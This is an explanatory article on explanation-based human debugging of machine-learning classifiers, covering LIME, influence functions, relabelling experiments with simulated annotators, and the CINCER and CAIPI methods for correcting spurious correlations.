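# Explanation-based human debugging of machine-learning models

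## What explanation-based debugging is and how its loop works

Explanation-based human debugging (EBHD) means fixing or reducing the bugs in a trained machine-learning model using feedback that people give in response to explanations of it. People look at the reasons for the model's predictions and say which ones are wrong, and a developer uses their corrections to improve the model. The name and definition come from *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021), a survey of work on natural language processing (NLP).

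Most of the models in this literature are classifiers, programs that put an input such as an email into one of several categories. A developer collects examples with the right answers attached (the labels), and a training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) until the outputs match the labels as closely as it can make them. The developer sets some labelled examples aside before training and measures the model's accuracy on them afterwards. This held-out test detects a model that has merely memorised its training examples, but it is much less effective at detecting a fault present throughout the collection, because the held-out examples share that fault.

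"Bug" has had several meanings in machine learning. Some researchers use it for mistakes in the code, others for an especially damaging or baffling error on a test example. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni take their definition from *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020), which defines a bug as contamination, anywhere in the process of learning or predicting, that makes the model predict wrongly or learn associations that cause errors. Adebayo and colleagues sort bugs by where the contamination enters. It may be in the training data, as when some labels are wrong, or when every photograph of a bird has a blue sky behind it and the model learns to associate sky with birds. It may be in the model, as when faulty code accidentally resets some of the parameters. It may also be in the input at the time of use, when that input is unlike anything in the training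 data. The obvious way to fix the wrong labels and the blue skies is to change the training data, while fixing the reset parameters means correcting the code.

Researchers also disagree about what "debugging" means. Some use it to mean finding the cause of an error. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni also require a repair, and their survey excludes papers that revealed bugs without fixing them. Either step can happen without the other. Someone can see from a heat map that a classifier relies on the sky but have no way to stop it, and corrected labels can improve a model even if nobody worked out what was wrong with it.

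### One classifier, once round the loop

The loop has three steps: showing people explanations, collecting their feedback, and updating the model. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) give a small example of the whole loop. They trained a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism in 20 Newsgroups, a widely used collection of internet discussion posts. The classifier labeled 94% of held-out posts correctly.

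Then they looked at an explanation, a short list of the words that had counted most towards one prediction. It included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class, so the word predicted the label very well in this collection. The held-out posts had the same sort of headers, so testing on them did not reveal the problem. This is a spurious correlation, a link that holds in the training data but is not a reason for the label.

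The feedback step takes little expertise here, since anyone who knows roughly what the two topics are about can strike "Posting" off the list. To update the model, the developer deletes the struck words from the training texts and retrains, running the training algorithm again on the changed data. In one of their experiments, Ribeiro and colleagues had crowd workers strike out the words. They also made a cleaned version of the data themselves, removing many of the features that would not carry over to other texts, and compared the two classifiers on 819 new web pages per class. The original classifier was 57.3% accurate, where guessing would give about 50%, and the cleaned one was 69.0% accurate. On the held-out newsgroup posts, the original did better, 94.0% against 88.6%, so a developer who relied on that test alone would have kept the model that did worse on the new pages. Checking whether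 such a repair has worked therefore requires test data from outside the flawed collection.

One round of debugging may not be enough. Ribeiro and colleagues report that once the headers were removed, the classifier relied instead on the names of frequent posters, which would generalise no better. A second round of explanations can reveal these names so that someone can remove them too. EBHD can run once or repeatedly, and repetition lets people fix the gross bugs first and the finer ones later. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni warn that corrections that each improve an individual prediction can together make the model worse overall.

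The feedback provider is the person who inspects and corrects the model. During development, this is often the developer who trains the model and organises the process. But a developer working on a classifier of medical records rarely knows enough medicine to judge the model's reasons, and may bring in doctors. After release, feedback can come from end users. For example, an email program might suggest a folder for each message, explain why, and let users object to the suggestion or the explanation.

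### What people see, and what they correct

A local explanation concerns one prediction, like the word list for a single post. A global explanation describes the model as a whole. Thirteen of the 15 studies in the 2021 survey used local explanations, alone or together with global ones. Nobody will read a local explanation for every training example, so Ribeiro and colleagues wrote a procedure for selecting examples. It takes the number of explanations a person is willing to read and picks examples that together cover the words that matter most often, with little repetition. Global explanations take less work to read but give less detail. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni cite the example of their own earlier system, FIND, which used only global explanations and worked better on a conspicuous bug (gender bias in a detector of abusive language) than on a subtle one (a shift between types of product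 in a classifier of reviews).

Explanations also differ in what they are made of. The commonest sort is feature attribution, which gives each part of the input, such as a word or a patch of pixels, a score for its contribution to the prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues obtained their word list with an attribution method of their own called LIME. For a text it works like this:

1. Write the text as a list of its words, each marked present or absent.
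2. Make thousands of altered copies, each with a random selection of the words deleted.
3. Run the classifier on every copy and record the probability *f*(*z*) that it gives to the class in question.
4. Give each copy *z* a weight according to its closeness to the original *x*. The weight is exp(−*D*(*x*,*z*)²/σ²), where *D* is a measure of distance between texts and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off.
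5. Fit a simple model *g* to these results. It adds up one number per word present, it may use no more than a fixed number of words (ten, in several of the experiments), and it should make the weighted sum of the squared gaps between *f* and *g* as small as possible.

The numbers in *g* are the explanation. If the number for "Posting" is 0.2, then according to *g*, deleting that word from texts close to this one lowers the probability of atheism by about 0.2. LIME uses only the classifier's outputs, so it applies to any classifier. However, *g* is only an approximation, good near one input at best. There is also some behaviour that the explanation can't express. For example, if a model labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro", a list of important patches won't show that the sepia tone is the reason.

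Example-based explanations use training examples to explain a model's prediction. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) estimate, without retraining the model, how a prediction would change if a given example had been left out of the training data. The examples with the largest estimated effect become the explanation.

The form of an explanation influences how people correct a model. People shown a list of words delete words or change their importance, while people shown an influential training example can check whether its label is right. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) tabulates many such pairings, including systems in which people respond to a model's rules with counterexamples. An early experiment also provides evidence of this influence. In *Toward Harnessing User Feedback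 For Machine Learning*, Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues (2007) gave 13 students printouts of emails that a program had sorted into folders, with three styles of explanation, and let them write any advice they liked. Keyword lists prompted 69% of the suggestions to reweight a feature, and explanations by a similar training email prompted 63% of the suggestions to combine features. The similar emails were also the hardest style to follow, since only four of the 13 students could use them to predict where the program would put a new message.

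Corrections in this field usually cover more than labels. In *active learning*, an older technique, people provide only labels. In explanatory interactive learning, as *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification* (2026) describes it, they can also correct the explanation. The form of a correction affects how much information it can convey. In *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations*, Hartmann and Sonntag (2022) point out that highlighted words show only which parts of a text matter, while a written sentence can add knowledge of the world or a causal reason. Written sentences are harder to use, and a common solution is to translate each one into a small rule that a computer can apply to unlabelled texts. Those texts are then added to the training set with the somewhat unreliable labels that the rule assigns.

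### Three ways to use a correction

The quickest way is to adjust the model's parameters directly, which works when a person can read them. A naive Bayes classifier estimates how typical each word is of each category and multiplies the estimates together, so a word's importance is a number that can be shown on screen as a bar. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) describes an imaginary engineer who wants a colleague's messages about hockey in her sports folder and his other messages elsewhere. She could wait until she had enough of his email to train the program, but the hockey season might be over by then. She could instead specify that "hockey" belongs to sports, which requires no retraining. But very few modern models have parameters that people can read this way.

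Developers can also change the training process. They can add a penalty that grows as the model's attributions move further from the ones people approve of, or they can switch off internal features that people judged irrelevant and retrain what remains. Both approaches require control of the training procedure, and some of the techniques suit only certain kinds of model.

In data repair, the developer uses people's corrections to relabel, remove, edit or add training examples, and then retrains the model. This can be used with any model, however complicated, because every trained model starts from training data and the repair changes nothing else. It also avoids a problem with explanations like LIME's. The simple model *g* is a stand-in for the classifier, so setting the number for "Posting" to zero in *g* doesn't change the classifier itself. According to *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback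 Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (2026), the main challenge for interactive systems built on stand-in models is bringing the original model closer to the corrected explanation when the explanation is not in the format of the model's inputs. An edited or added training example is already in that format. Data repair cannot directly make the model ignore a false clue. It supplies data in which the clue predicts the label less well, and the developer has to test whether the retrained model stops using it.

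Retraining a large model from scratch takes a lot of computation, so developers often fine-tune the trained model instead, continuing its training on new or altered data. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) fine-tune image classifiers that first score a picture for nameable properties, or concepts, and then classify it from those scores. An expert reviews the concepts and removes unwanted ones, such as "beach" in a bird classifier, which is a form of feedback on a global explanation. Enouen and Galhotra argue that deletion alone is not enough, because other concepts may still carry information about the beach, and a model that depended heavily on the deleted concept may perform badly without it.

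Their program, CBDebug, therefore uses the expert's verdict to change the data. It records how strongly each training picture shows the unwanted concepts. It then copies these records and shuffles the labels, which removes any link between beach and bird, and trains a small classifier to tell shuffled records from real ones. If that classifier gives a picture's record the probability η of being shuffled, the picture gets the weight η/(1−η). A waterbird on grass therefore gets much more weight than a waterbird on a beach, which looks typical of the real data. The program further edits the pictures whose backgrounds agree with their labels, then fine-tunes the model on the resulting data. Accuracy on the group of pictures where the model did worst rose by up to 26% over the original model. Enouen and Galhotra collected the verdicts on concepts from people and from a language model used in their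 place.

### From "explanatory debugging" to the 2021 survey

The idea predates the deep networks researchers now apply it to. In 2007, Stumpf and colleagues asked whether users could advise a learning program if it showed its reasons. Three years later, *Explanatory Debugging* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2010) made the exchange two-way. Its prototype, AutoCoder, helped social scientists assign category codes to passages of a transcript. It displayed the words behind each code, and users could delete a reason or add their own. Seventy-four people tried it in four versions. Corrections made with one version improved the program significantly over a baseline that used only the changed codes, but the other three versions produced no significant change, and many corrections did more harm than good. By 2015, Kulesza and colleagues had added design principles. Explanations should be truthful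 and complete without overwhelming the user, and corrections should be easy to make and undo, with visible effects. Teso and colleagues call explanatory debugging the first framework to make explicit use of explanations in interactive machine learning.

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni found 15 studies that met their definition. Eleven changed the training data, four adjusted parameters and four changed the training process. Some did two of these. The counts in the table below come from their classification.

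| Who gave the feedback | Studies | Of these, changed the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Participants selected by the researchers | 7 | 5 |
| Crowd workers | 3 | 2 |
| A simulated annotator | 4 | 4 |
| Not reported | 1 | 0 |

All four simulations concern data repair. Three of them deliberately mislabelled training examples and then corrected the labels. No study with human participants did this, so the survey contains no evidence from people on repairing mislabelled examples. The studies also cover a narrow range. Every study used English text, 13 of the 15 included text classification, five used 20 Newsgroups, and only two tested pre-trained language models, which already dominated the field when the survey appeared.

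A simulated annotator is a program that already has the right answers. In one of the four simulations, by Teso and Kersting, a statistical procedure marked 20% of the words as relevant, and the program answered every query from that list. Koh and Liang flipped the labels of a random 10% of their training examples and used the true labels as the feedback. Such a program never makes mistakes or gets tired. Simulation is therefore easy to run and useful for ruling methods out, since an explanation that does not lead a perfect annotator to the faulty examples is unlikely to do better with a real one. Success in simulation is weaker evidence that a method will work with people, who make mistakes. The students in the experiment by Stumpf and colleagues disagreed with the classifier about 28% of the emails, and in 6% the students were wrong, judging by where the emails' owner had filed them. Hartmann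 and Sonntag cite a study in which annotators took twice as long when they had to highlight their reasons as well as choose a label, and they warn of impatience and sloppiness.

Even when a perfect annotator chooses extra training examples, a model may improve because it has more data rather than because of the annotator's choices. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) addresses this by varying the teacher who decides which artificially altered images join the training set. In most experiments the teacher is a network trained on data without the spurious correlation, and in a few it is a human. A control teacher accepts or rejects each image at random.

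## Experiments with simulated annotators: relabelling suspicious training examples

An annotator can't check every label in a large training set, so they need to know which to check first. To test ways of choosing, researchers deliberately flip some labels and simulate an annotator who works down a ranking of the training examples, starting with the most suspicious, and corrects any flipped labels. Most of these rankings use the influence function, a statistical tool that Koh and Liang adapted for this purpose.

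### Deriving the influence function

Measuring the effect of each training example by deleting it would require retraining the model once per example. The influence function instead estimates these effects from the already trained model.

Let *L*(*z*, θ) be the loss on an example *z* when the model has parameters θ. For a classifier, this is usually minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. Training on *n* examples finds the parameters θ̂ that minimise the average loss *R*(θ). The derivation then goes as follows:

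1. Give one example *z* a small extra weight ε. The best parameters now minimise *R*(θ) + ε*L*(*z*, θ) and lie at θ̂ + Δ, a small step from the old ones.
2. At a minimum, the slope is zero in every direction. Therefore ∇*R*(θ̂ + Δ) + ε∇*L*(*z*, θ̂ + Δ) = 0, where the gradient ∇ lists the slope for each parameter.
3. The slope of *R* was zero at θ̂, so after a small step it is about *H*Δ. Here *H* is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of *R*, which measures how sharply the average loss curves. This gives *H*Δ + ε∇*L*(*z*, θ̂) ≈ 0.
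4. Solve for the step: Δ ≈ −ε*H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*, θ̂).
5. The loss on a test case *t* changes by its own gradient times this step. Dividing by ε gives the influence of *z* on *t*:

*I*(*z*, *t*) = −∇*L*(*t*, θ̂)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, θ̂)

The gradient on the right is the training example's pull on the parameters, which is strong when the model fits that example badly. *H*⁻¹ determines how far the parameters move in response. They move little in directions that would raise the loss on many other training examples, and further in directions that would raise it on few. The gradient on the left measures how much this move affects the test case.

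Removing an example is the same as giving it an extra weight of −1/*n*, so it changes the test loss by about −*I*(*z*, *t*)/*n*. A positive *I* therefore means that the training example harms the prediction. Some researchers reverse the sign. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), a positive score means that removing the example would lower the model's confidence in its prediction.

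The derivation assumes that the average loss is bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point, and that training has reached that point. Logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted features, meets these conditions when the developer penalizes large parameters, but neural networks generally do not meet them.

### A worked example with one parameter

Suppose ten training emails contain the word "prize", and a classifier with a single parameter θ gives such emails a probability *p* = 1/(1 + e^−θ) of being spam. All ten are spam, but two are mislabelled "ordinary". Training sets *p* to the proportion of spam labels, 0.8, which makes θ̂ about 1.39.

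The gradient of the loss is *p* − 1 = −0.2 for each email labelled spam and *p* = 0.8 for each labelled ordinary. The Hessian is *p*(1 − *p*) = 0.16. The test case is a new spam email that contains "prize", with gradient −0.2. The influence of a mislabelled email on its loss is −(−0.2) × 0.8 / 0.16 = 1, so removing the mislabelled email should lower the test loss by about 1/10. This model is simple enough to refit exactly, so the estimates can be compared with the true changes in loss.

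| Effect of removing one email | Correctly labelled | Mislabelled |
|---|---|---|
| Change in θ, estimated | −0.125 | +0.500 |
| Change in θ, refitted | −0.134 | +0.693 |
| Change in test loss, estimated | +0.025 | −0.100 |
| Change in test loss, refitted | +0.028 | −0.105 |
| Change in the email's own loss, estimated | +0.025 | +0.400 |
| Change in the email's own loss, refitted | +0.028 | +0.588 |

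The last two rows use the removed email as its own test case. The size of this *self-influence* is 16 times as large for a mislabelled email as for a correctly labelled one, and computing it requires no test data. Intuitively, the rest of the data gives little support to a wrong label, so the model fits a mislabelled email much worse once that email is removed from training.

Ranking by loss would find the same two emails here, because the model represents all ten identically. The two rankings can differ when the emails contain different words. If two emails have the same loss, the one with rarer words will tend to have more self-influence, since fewer other emails constrain the relevant parameters.

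### Choosing which labels to check

Koh and Liang tested self-influence on Enron1, a collection of spam and ordinary emails, with 4,147 examples for training and 1,035 for testing. They flipped 10% of the training labels, trained a logistic regression on the words in each email, and had the simulated annotator check the training emails in order of self-influence. They repeated this 40 times with different flips. For the same number of emails checked, ordering by self-influence uncovered more of the flipped labels and gave better test accuracy than checking the emails with the highest loss or checking at random. Loss is a stronger baseline than random checking because it takes almost no computation and already picks out labels that conflict with the model's predictions.

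Self-influence scores each example separately and ignores the model's actual mistakes. Khanna, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting Black Box Predictions using Fisher Kernels*, start from those mistakes. They set aside 500 Enron emails with trusted labels, flipped 20% of the remaining labels, and looked for the training emails most responsible for the model's errors on the trusted ones. They measured similarity with the Fisher kernel, which treats two examples as close if a small change in the parameters would affect the model's fit to both in the same way. They then searched step by step for training emails that were close to the errors but not near-copies of each other. They prove that, for losses like the one above, choosing the training example with the most influence on a single test example is a special case of their method.

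Their method fixed more flipped labels than self-influence or random checking and gave higher test accuracy. Part of this advantage may come from the trusted labels on 500 emails. All the methods trained on those emails, but self-influence did not use the model's errors on them to decide what to check.

Khanna and colleagues also tested their method on MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, without planting any errors. They selected the training images most responsible for a network's misreadings of 4s and 9s, removed them and retrained. Accuracy improved with up to 200 images removed and fell back at 300, while removing random images generally made it worse. Removing only the 50 worst-formed digits among the 300, which they picked by eye, helped about as much as removing the method's top 100 but less than removing its top 200. However, they chose the images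 using errors on the test set and measured the improvement on the same test set, so the gain on new digits could well be smaller.

A ranking does not determine how many training examples the annotator should check. Han and Ghosh (2020), in *Model-Agnostic Explanations using Minimal Forcing Subsets*, look for a small set of training examples whose removal would reverse a given prediction. Their program trains a second model to fit the data as well as possible while giving the opposite answer. The training example whose loss rises most under this second model is most responsible for the original answer. The program removes that example, updates both models and repeats until the second model fits the remaining data almost as well as the first.

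Han and Ghosh built these sets of training examples for confident errors on validation data, using the Enron emails with several proportions of flipped labels. For comparison, they took the same number of top-ranked examples from influence functions and from another example-based method, and the same number at random. Their sets contained the most flipped labels, and correcting those labels gave the highest test accuracy. The approach needs correct validation labels, because otherwise a confident "error" could be a correct prediction.

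An earlier formulation skips the search for wrong labels altogether. In 2016, Cadamuro, Gilad-Bachrach and Zhu, in *Debugging Machine Learning Models*, asked for the smallest change to the training labels that would correct a given test error after retraining. They choose the change ∆ that minimises

Fixloss(∆) + λ · Complexity(∆)

Fixloss is the retrained model's loss on the test error, Complexity measures how much the labels change, and λ sets the balance between them. For linear regression, the problem has an exact solution. For a single error on an input *x\**, it favours changing the label of the training input *xᵢ* for which |*x\**ᵀ(*X*ᵀ*X*)⁻¹*xᵢ*| is largest, where *X* is the matrix of training inputs. This resembles the influence formula but does not include the recorded labels, so the solution selects the labels with the most leverage over the error, whether or not they are wrong.

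Cadamuro and colleagues trained ensembles of decision trees on 500,000 records of flights to predict delays of more than 15 minutes, and allowed between 10 and 100 label changes for each wrongly predicted flight. Because the models were complex, they had to rank training examples by similarity to that flight. Similarity measures based on an example's path through the trees often reduced the error on the flight several times as much as plain distance between inputs did, and the label changes had no significant effect on the rest of the test set. But they planted no wrong labels, so many of the labels they changed were presumably accurate records of whether a flight was late, and a real annotator would have to refuse to change them.

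### CINCER: checking the reason for a suspicion

The methods so far work on a finished dataset. In *skeptical learning*, labelled examples arrive one at a time, for instance from an app that asks its user what they are doing and sometimes gets a wrong answer. When the model strongly disagrees with a new label, the program asks the user to check it. This leaves earlier mistakes in the training data, where they can make the model disagree with new labels that are correct. CINCER, the program that Teso, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2021), in *Interactive Label Cleaning with Example-based Explanations*, propose, has the user check the old data too:

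1. A new example arrives with a label. CINCER takes the probability of the label that the model considers most likely and subtracts the probability of the label that came with the example.
2. If this difference is below a threshold, 0.2 in the experiments, CINCER adds the example to the training set unchanged.
3. Otherwise, it searches the training examples that carry the model's preferred label and uses an influence formula to find the one that most supports the suspicion. Without this example, the model would give the new label a higher probability.
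4. The annotator sees both examples and can relabel either or both.
5. CINCER updates the training set and retrains the model.

Suppose a new image is labelled 7 but the model predicts 1. CINCER might then show the annotator an older image labelled 1. If the older image is a 1, the new label is probably wrong. If it is a badly written 7, its incorrect label may be why the model predicted 1, and the annotator can correct it. Teso and colleagues call the older image a "counter-example", although it is already in the training set and CINCER adds no examples to break a false association.

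The CINCER experiments used five datasets: census records with incomes, breast cancer measurements, 20 Newsgroups, MNIST, and the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST. Each experiment ran five times with 20% of the training labels corrupted at random, including labels in the small initial training set. The models were logistic regression and two kinds of neural network. One baseline was skeptical learning, which checks only new examples. The other found an older example in the same way as CINCER, but deleted it instead of relabelling it when the annotator judged the new label correct.

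CINCER corrected between 33% and 80% more labels than these alternatives and produced more accurate models, as measured by the F1 score. This score combines the share of a category's examples that the model finds with the share of its guesses for that category that are right. CINCER generally detected about 75% of the mislabelled examples, against about 50% for other methods, and only about 5% of its questions involved no wrong label. A version that chose the nearest older example instead of the most influential one produced less accurate models, even on the census data, where it corrected just as many labels. This suggests that choosing examples by influence helps to find labels worth correcting.

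The number of questions was similar across methods, but CINCER's annotator had more labels to check because each CINCER question covers two labels, while a skeptical-learning question covers one. Roughly a third of the corrections made with CINCER were to older examples, which skeptical learning never revisits.

These experiments also cannot show whether the explanation helps people, because the simulated annotator has access to the true label of each image whether or not it is shown the other image. Likewise, the program in the Enron experiments would restore a flipped label just as reliably if the example were picked at random.

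### Are influence estimates accurate in deep networks?

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni list logistic regression as the model in all three Enron studies. This is the easy case because the assumptions behind influence functions hold for logistic regression. Teso and colleagues found the standard estimates unreliable in neural networks, so they replaced the Hessian with the Fisher information matrix, computed only for the last layer. This matrix uses only gradients and avoids the negative curvatures that disrupt the usual calculation. Versions that used Fisher information generally did better than Koh and Liang's approximation in tests of how many of the highest-scoring older examples were mislabelled.

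Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested influence estimates by removing training examples one at a time, training the network further without each one, and comparing the true changes in test loss with the estimates. They mainly measured agreement by the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. For a small network on Iris, a dataset of measurements of 150 flowers, the correlation was 0.97 when training included weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without it. Widening a network from 8 units to 50 reduced the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. On MNIST with weight decay, the correlation for the test image with the highest loss was 0.87 for a network with 2,600 parameters and 0.22 for ResNet-50, a much deeper network.

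On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test images that Basu and colleagues tried. But retraining was a poor standard of comparison at this scale. When they trained the original model for longer on all the images, the loss on one of the test images fell by 0.679, which could easily hide the effect of removing a single image.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, reply that the estimates are fairly accurate, but for a quantity other than the effect of retraining. They divide the mismatch with retraining into five parts. First, retraining from scratch can end at different parameters from retraining that starts at the current ones. Second, the damping term that researchers add to make *H* invertible keeps the estimated parameters close to the current ones. Third, most networks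 stop training before they reach a minimum, so retraining also includes the effect of training for longer. Only the other two parts are approximation errors, which come from treating a nonlinear response as linear and from computing *H*⁻¹ only roughly. In their experiments, these two errors were much smaller than the other three parts.

They then defined what influence functions do estimate, which is how the model would change if training put less weight on the example while also penalising any departure from the model's current predictions and parameters. They call this the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). The table gives the Spearman correlation between influence estimates and three versions of the true effect on MNIST.

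| Network | Retrained from scratch | Retrained from current parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Bae and colleagues removed only 20 examples per network, so the individual figures are rough. They also chose the examples at random, whereas Basu and colleagues mostly tested those with the highest estimated influence. The random choice probably explains some of the near-zero correlations, because Basu and colleagues found that the estimates get worse for less influential examples. An annotator who checks only the highest-ranked examples needs only that part of the ranking to be accurate.

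The more relevant test for finding wrong labels is whether they rank near the top. Bae and colleagues gave random labels to 10% of the examples in a subset of MNIST and ranked the whole subset by self-influence. Checking the first 20% of the PBRF ranking found over 80% of the mislabelled examples, compared with about 20% expected from random checking. Ordinary influence functions gave similar results. The experiment did not include a ranking by loss, so it doesn't show whether influence is worth the extra computation in a neural network.

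In a second reply, *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) dispute part of the original evidence. They repeated the Iris experiment 50 times and found no significant effect of width or depth on the correlation. They also point out that Basu and colleagues reported no statistical tests. On larger networks and datasets, however, Epifano and colleagues also saw the correlation fall sharply. They suspect the checking procedure was at fault, because the loss fluctuated during retraining, a sign that the network had left the minimum around which they had estimated influence. *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima* (2025) derived upper limits on the estimation error that involve the validation set, the examples on which a developer measures harm.

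The replies support using influence to decide which labels to check, but influence still doesn't reliably predict how a deep network will behave after the repair, because a developer who retrains from scratch gets the result in the table's first column. Retraining and testing the network is still the only dependable way to find out. The same caution applies to the influence methods since developed for language models.

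### Systematic label errors

Randomly flipped labels are unusually easy to find. They are scattered, and most similar examples have correct labels, so the model learns the right pattern and the flipped labels conflict with it. Real labelling mistakes often have a common cause, such as an ambiguous instruction or a group of labellers with the same misconception. If most similar examples share a mistake, the model learns it.

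Suppose, for example, that all ten "prize" emails are in fact ordinary messages from a raffle, so the eight spam labels are wrong and the two ordinary labels are right. The recorded labels and gradients are the same as before, so the two correct labels now have 16 times the self-influence of the wrong ones. An annotator who worked down the ranking would check the correct labels first. Ranking by loss would fail in the same way. A trusted set of validation emails could reveal the problem, provided it included raffle messages and its labellers did not share the misconception.

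The annotator may also share the mistake found in the data. In these simulations, the "true" labels are the ones that came with the dataset. A person who also takes raffle messages for spam would confirm the eight wrong labels and change the two right ones, leaving the data worse. None of the label-flipping experiments above includes an annotator whose mistakes match those in the data. Teso and colleagues leave systematic noise to future work and suggest measuring the influence of whole groups of examples, since many wrong labels together may make an example look suspicious.

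Other faults involve no wrong labels. Koh and Liang created one in a set of 20,000 hospital records, which they used to predict whether diabetic patients would return within 30 days. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the children who had not, so that three of the remaining four had returned, and the model then misclassified many children in the test set. The model's parameters did not reveal the problem, since 14 of the 127 features had larger weights than the one that marked a patient as a child. Influence functions revealed it by showing that, for one misclassified child, the four children in the training data were each 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient. But all four had correct labels, so an annotator checking them would have had nothing to change, and the data instead needed more children who had not returned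 to hospital.

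## Theory and simulation: adding examples that break a false association

Developers often need to add examples to correct a spurious correlation, as they would to fill the gap in Koh and Liang's hospital records. If nearly every bird in the training photographs has sky behind it, adding photographs of birds on the ground would weaken the association between birds and sky. The developer has to decide how to make such examples and how many to add.

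### CAIPI: turning a correction into altered copies

Teso and Kersting (2019), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, proposed a procedure called CAIPI that makes the new examples from people's corrections to explanations. It starts with a few labelled examples and a large pool of unlabelled ones:

1. Train the classifier on the labelled examples.
2. Choose an example from the pool, usually one about which the classifier is unsure.
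3. Show the annotator the example, the predicted label and an explanation. Teso and Kersting use LIME, limited to the few words or pixels that count most.
4. Respond to the annotator's verdict.
   - If the prediction is wrong, the annotator gives the correct label.
   - If the prediction is right but the explanation includes irrelevant parts, the annotator marks them. For each marked part, CAIPI makes *c* copies of the example with that part changed and the label kept.
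   - If the prediction and the explanation are both right, the annotator has nothing to correct.
5. Add the example and any copies to the training set, retrain, and repeat until the budget runs out or the model is good enough.

With *c* = 3, CAIPI makes six copies when two words are marked irrelevant. It can change the marked part to a random value, an alternative value, or the value from another training example of the same class. Using a value from the same class is a weak choice for a spurious feature such as the sky behind a bird, because most other bird images have sky in them too.

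In CAIPI, the user doesn't correct the explanation when the prediction is wrong, even though the explanation must then be wrong too. CAIPI therefore creates counterexamples only when the classifier relies on a false clue but still predicts correctly. Choosing cases the classifier is unsure about may also hide the problem, because a classifier that relies on a strong false clue will often be confident.

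A linear classifier that separates the two classes with the widest possible margin shows why the copies help. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, and only the training examples closest to the boundary determine the weights. If two copies of one example both lie at that closest distance and differ only in an irrelevant feature, which is 0 in one and 1 in the other, their scores are equal, so the weight on that feature must be zero. This argument requires a linear classifier, classes that a straight boundary can separate, and copies that end up at the margin.

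### How many examples a repair takes

Suppose a token, such as a word from a message header, appears in 80 of 100 posts of class A and in 10 of 100 posts of class B, but has nothing to do with either topic. A naive Bayes classifier compares the two rates and treats the token as evidence for A at odds of eight to one. The association disappears when the rates are equal, and there are several ways to equalize them.

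| Repair | Posts added | Rate in A | Rate in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 80% | 10% |
| Delete the token from every post | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Add A posts without the token | 700 | 80/800 = 10% | 10% |
| Add B posts with the token | 350 | 80% | 360/450 = 80% |
| Add 65 A posts without it and 75 B posts with it | 140 | 80/165 ≈ 48% | 85/175 ≈ 49% |
| Copy every post, switching the token on or off | 200 | 100/200 = 50% | 100/200 = 50% |

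Adding posts to only one class takes five times as many posts as adding to both, and it distorts the proportions of the classes. After 700 additions there are eight A posts for every B post, which may lead the classifier to favour A in doubtful cases. Adding to both classes keeps them nearly equal in size.

CAIPI would not produce the last row of the table by itself. LIME scores only the words present in a text, so the annotator can strike out the token but can't object when the model relies on its absence. Adding one stripped copy of each of the 80 A posts that contain the token lowers its rate in A to 80/180, or 44%, which is still more than four times the rate in B. Lowering it to 10% would take 700 stripped copies, nearly nine per post. For the wide-margin classifier, however, a single well-placed pair could be enough, so the number of counterexamples needed depends on the model as well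 as the data.

Deletion is by far the least work here, and Ribeiro and colleagues had crowd workers do it. It works because a word can be removed without being replaced, but a photograph must have some background and a cell must have some size. Equal rates also guarantee less than deletion does. They remove the association for a classifier that treats each word separately, but a neural network could still use the token in combination with other words, for instance if all the added A posts came from one author with a distinctive style.

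### CAIPI with a simulated annotator

Teso and Kersting tested the altered copies on a version of Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of 70,000 images of clothing in ten classes. Each image had a 4 × 4 pixel patch in a random corner. The patch's shade depended on the label in the training images and was random in the test images. For every training image, they added one, three or five copies with the patch randomised. They compared this method with training that penalised the network's sensitivity to the patch.

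| Correction | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.8% | 48.2% |
| 1 copy per image | 93.8% | 82.1% |
| 3 copies per image | 92.2% | 85.1% |
| 5 copies per image | 92.4% | 85.8% |
| Penalty during training | 89.8% | 85.3% |

The copies contain no new pictures of clothing, so the improvement probably didn't come from simply having more data. Most of the gain came from the first copy. But this experiment tests only the repair. The program chose no examples and nobody had to interpret an explanation, because the experimenters knew where every patch was and corrected every image. A person would have had to mark tens of thousands of patches to do the same, unless someone noticed the pattern and automated the change.

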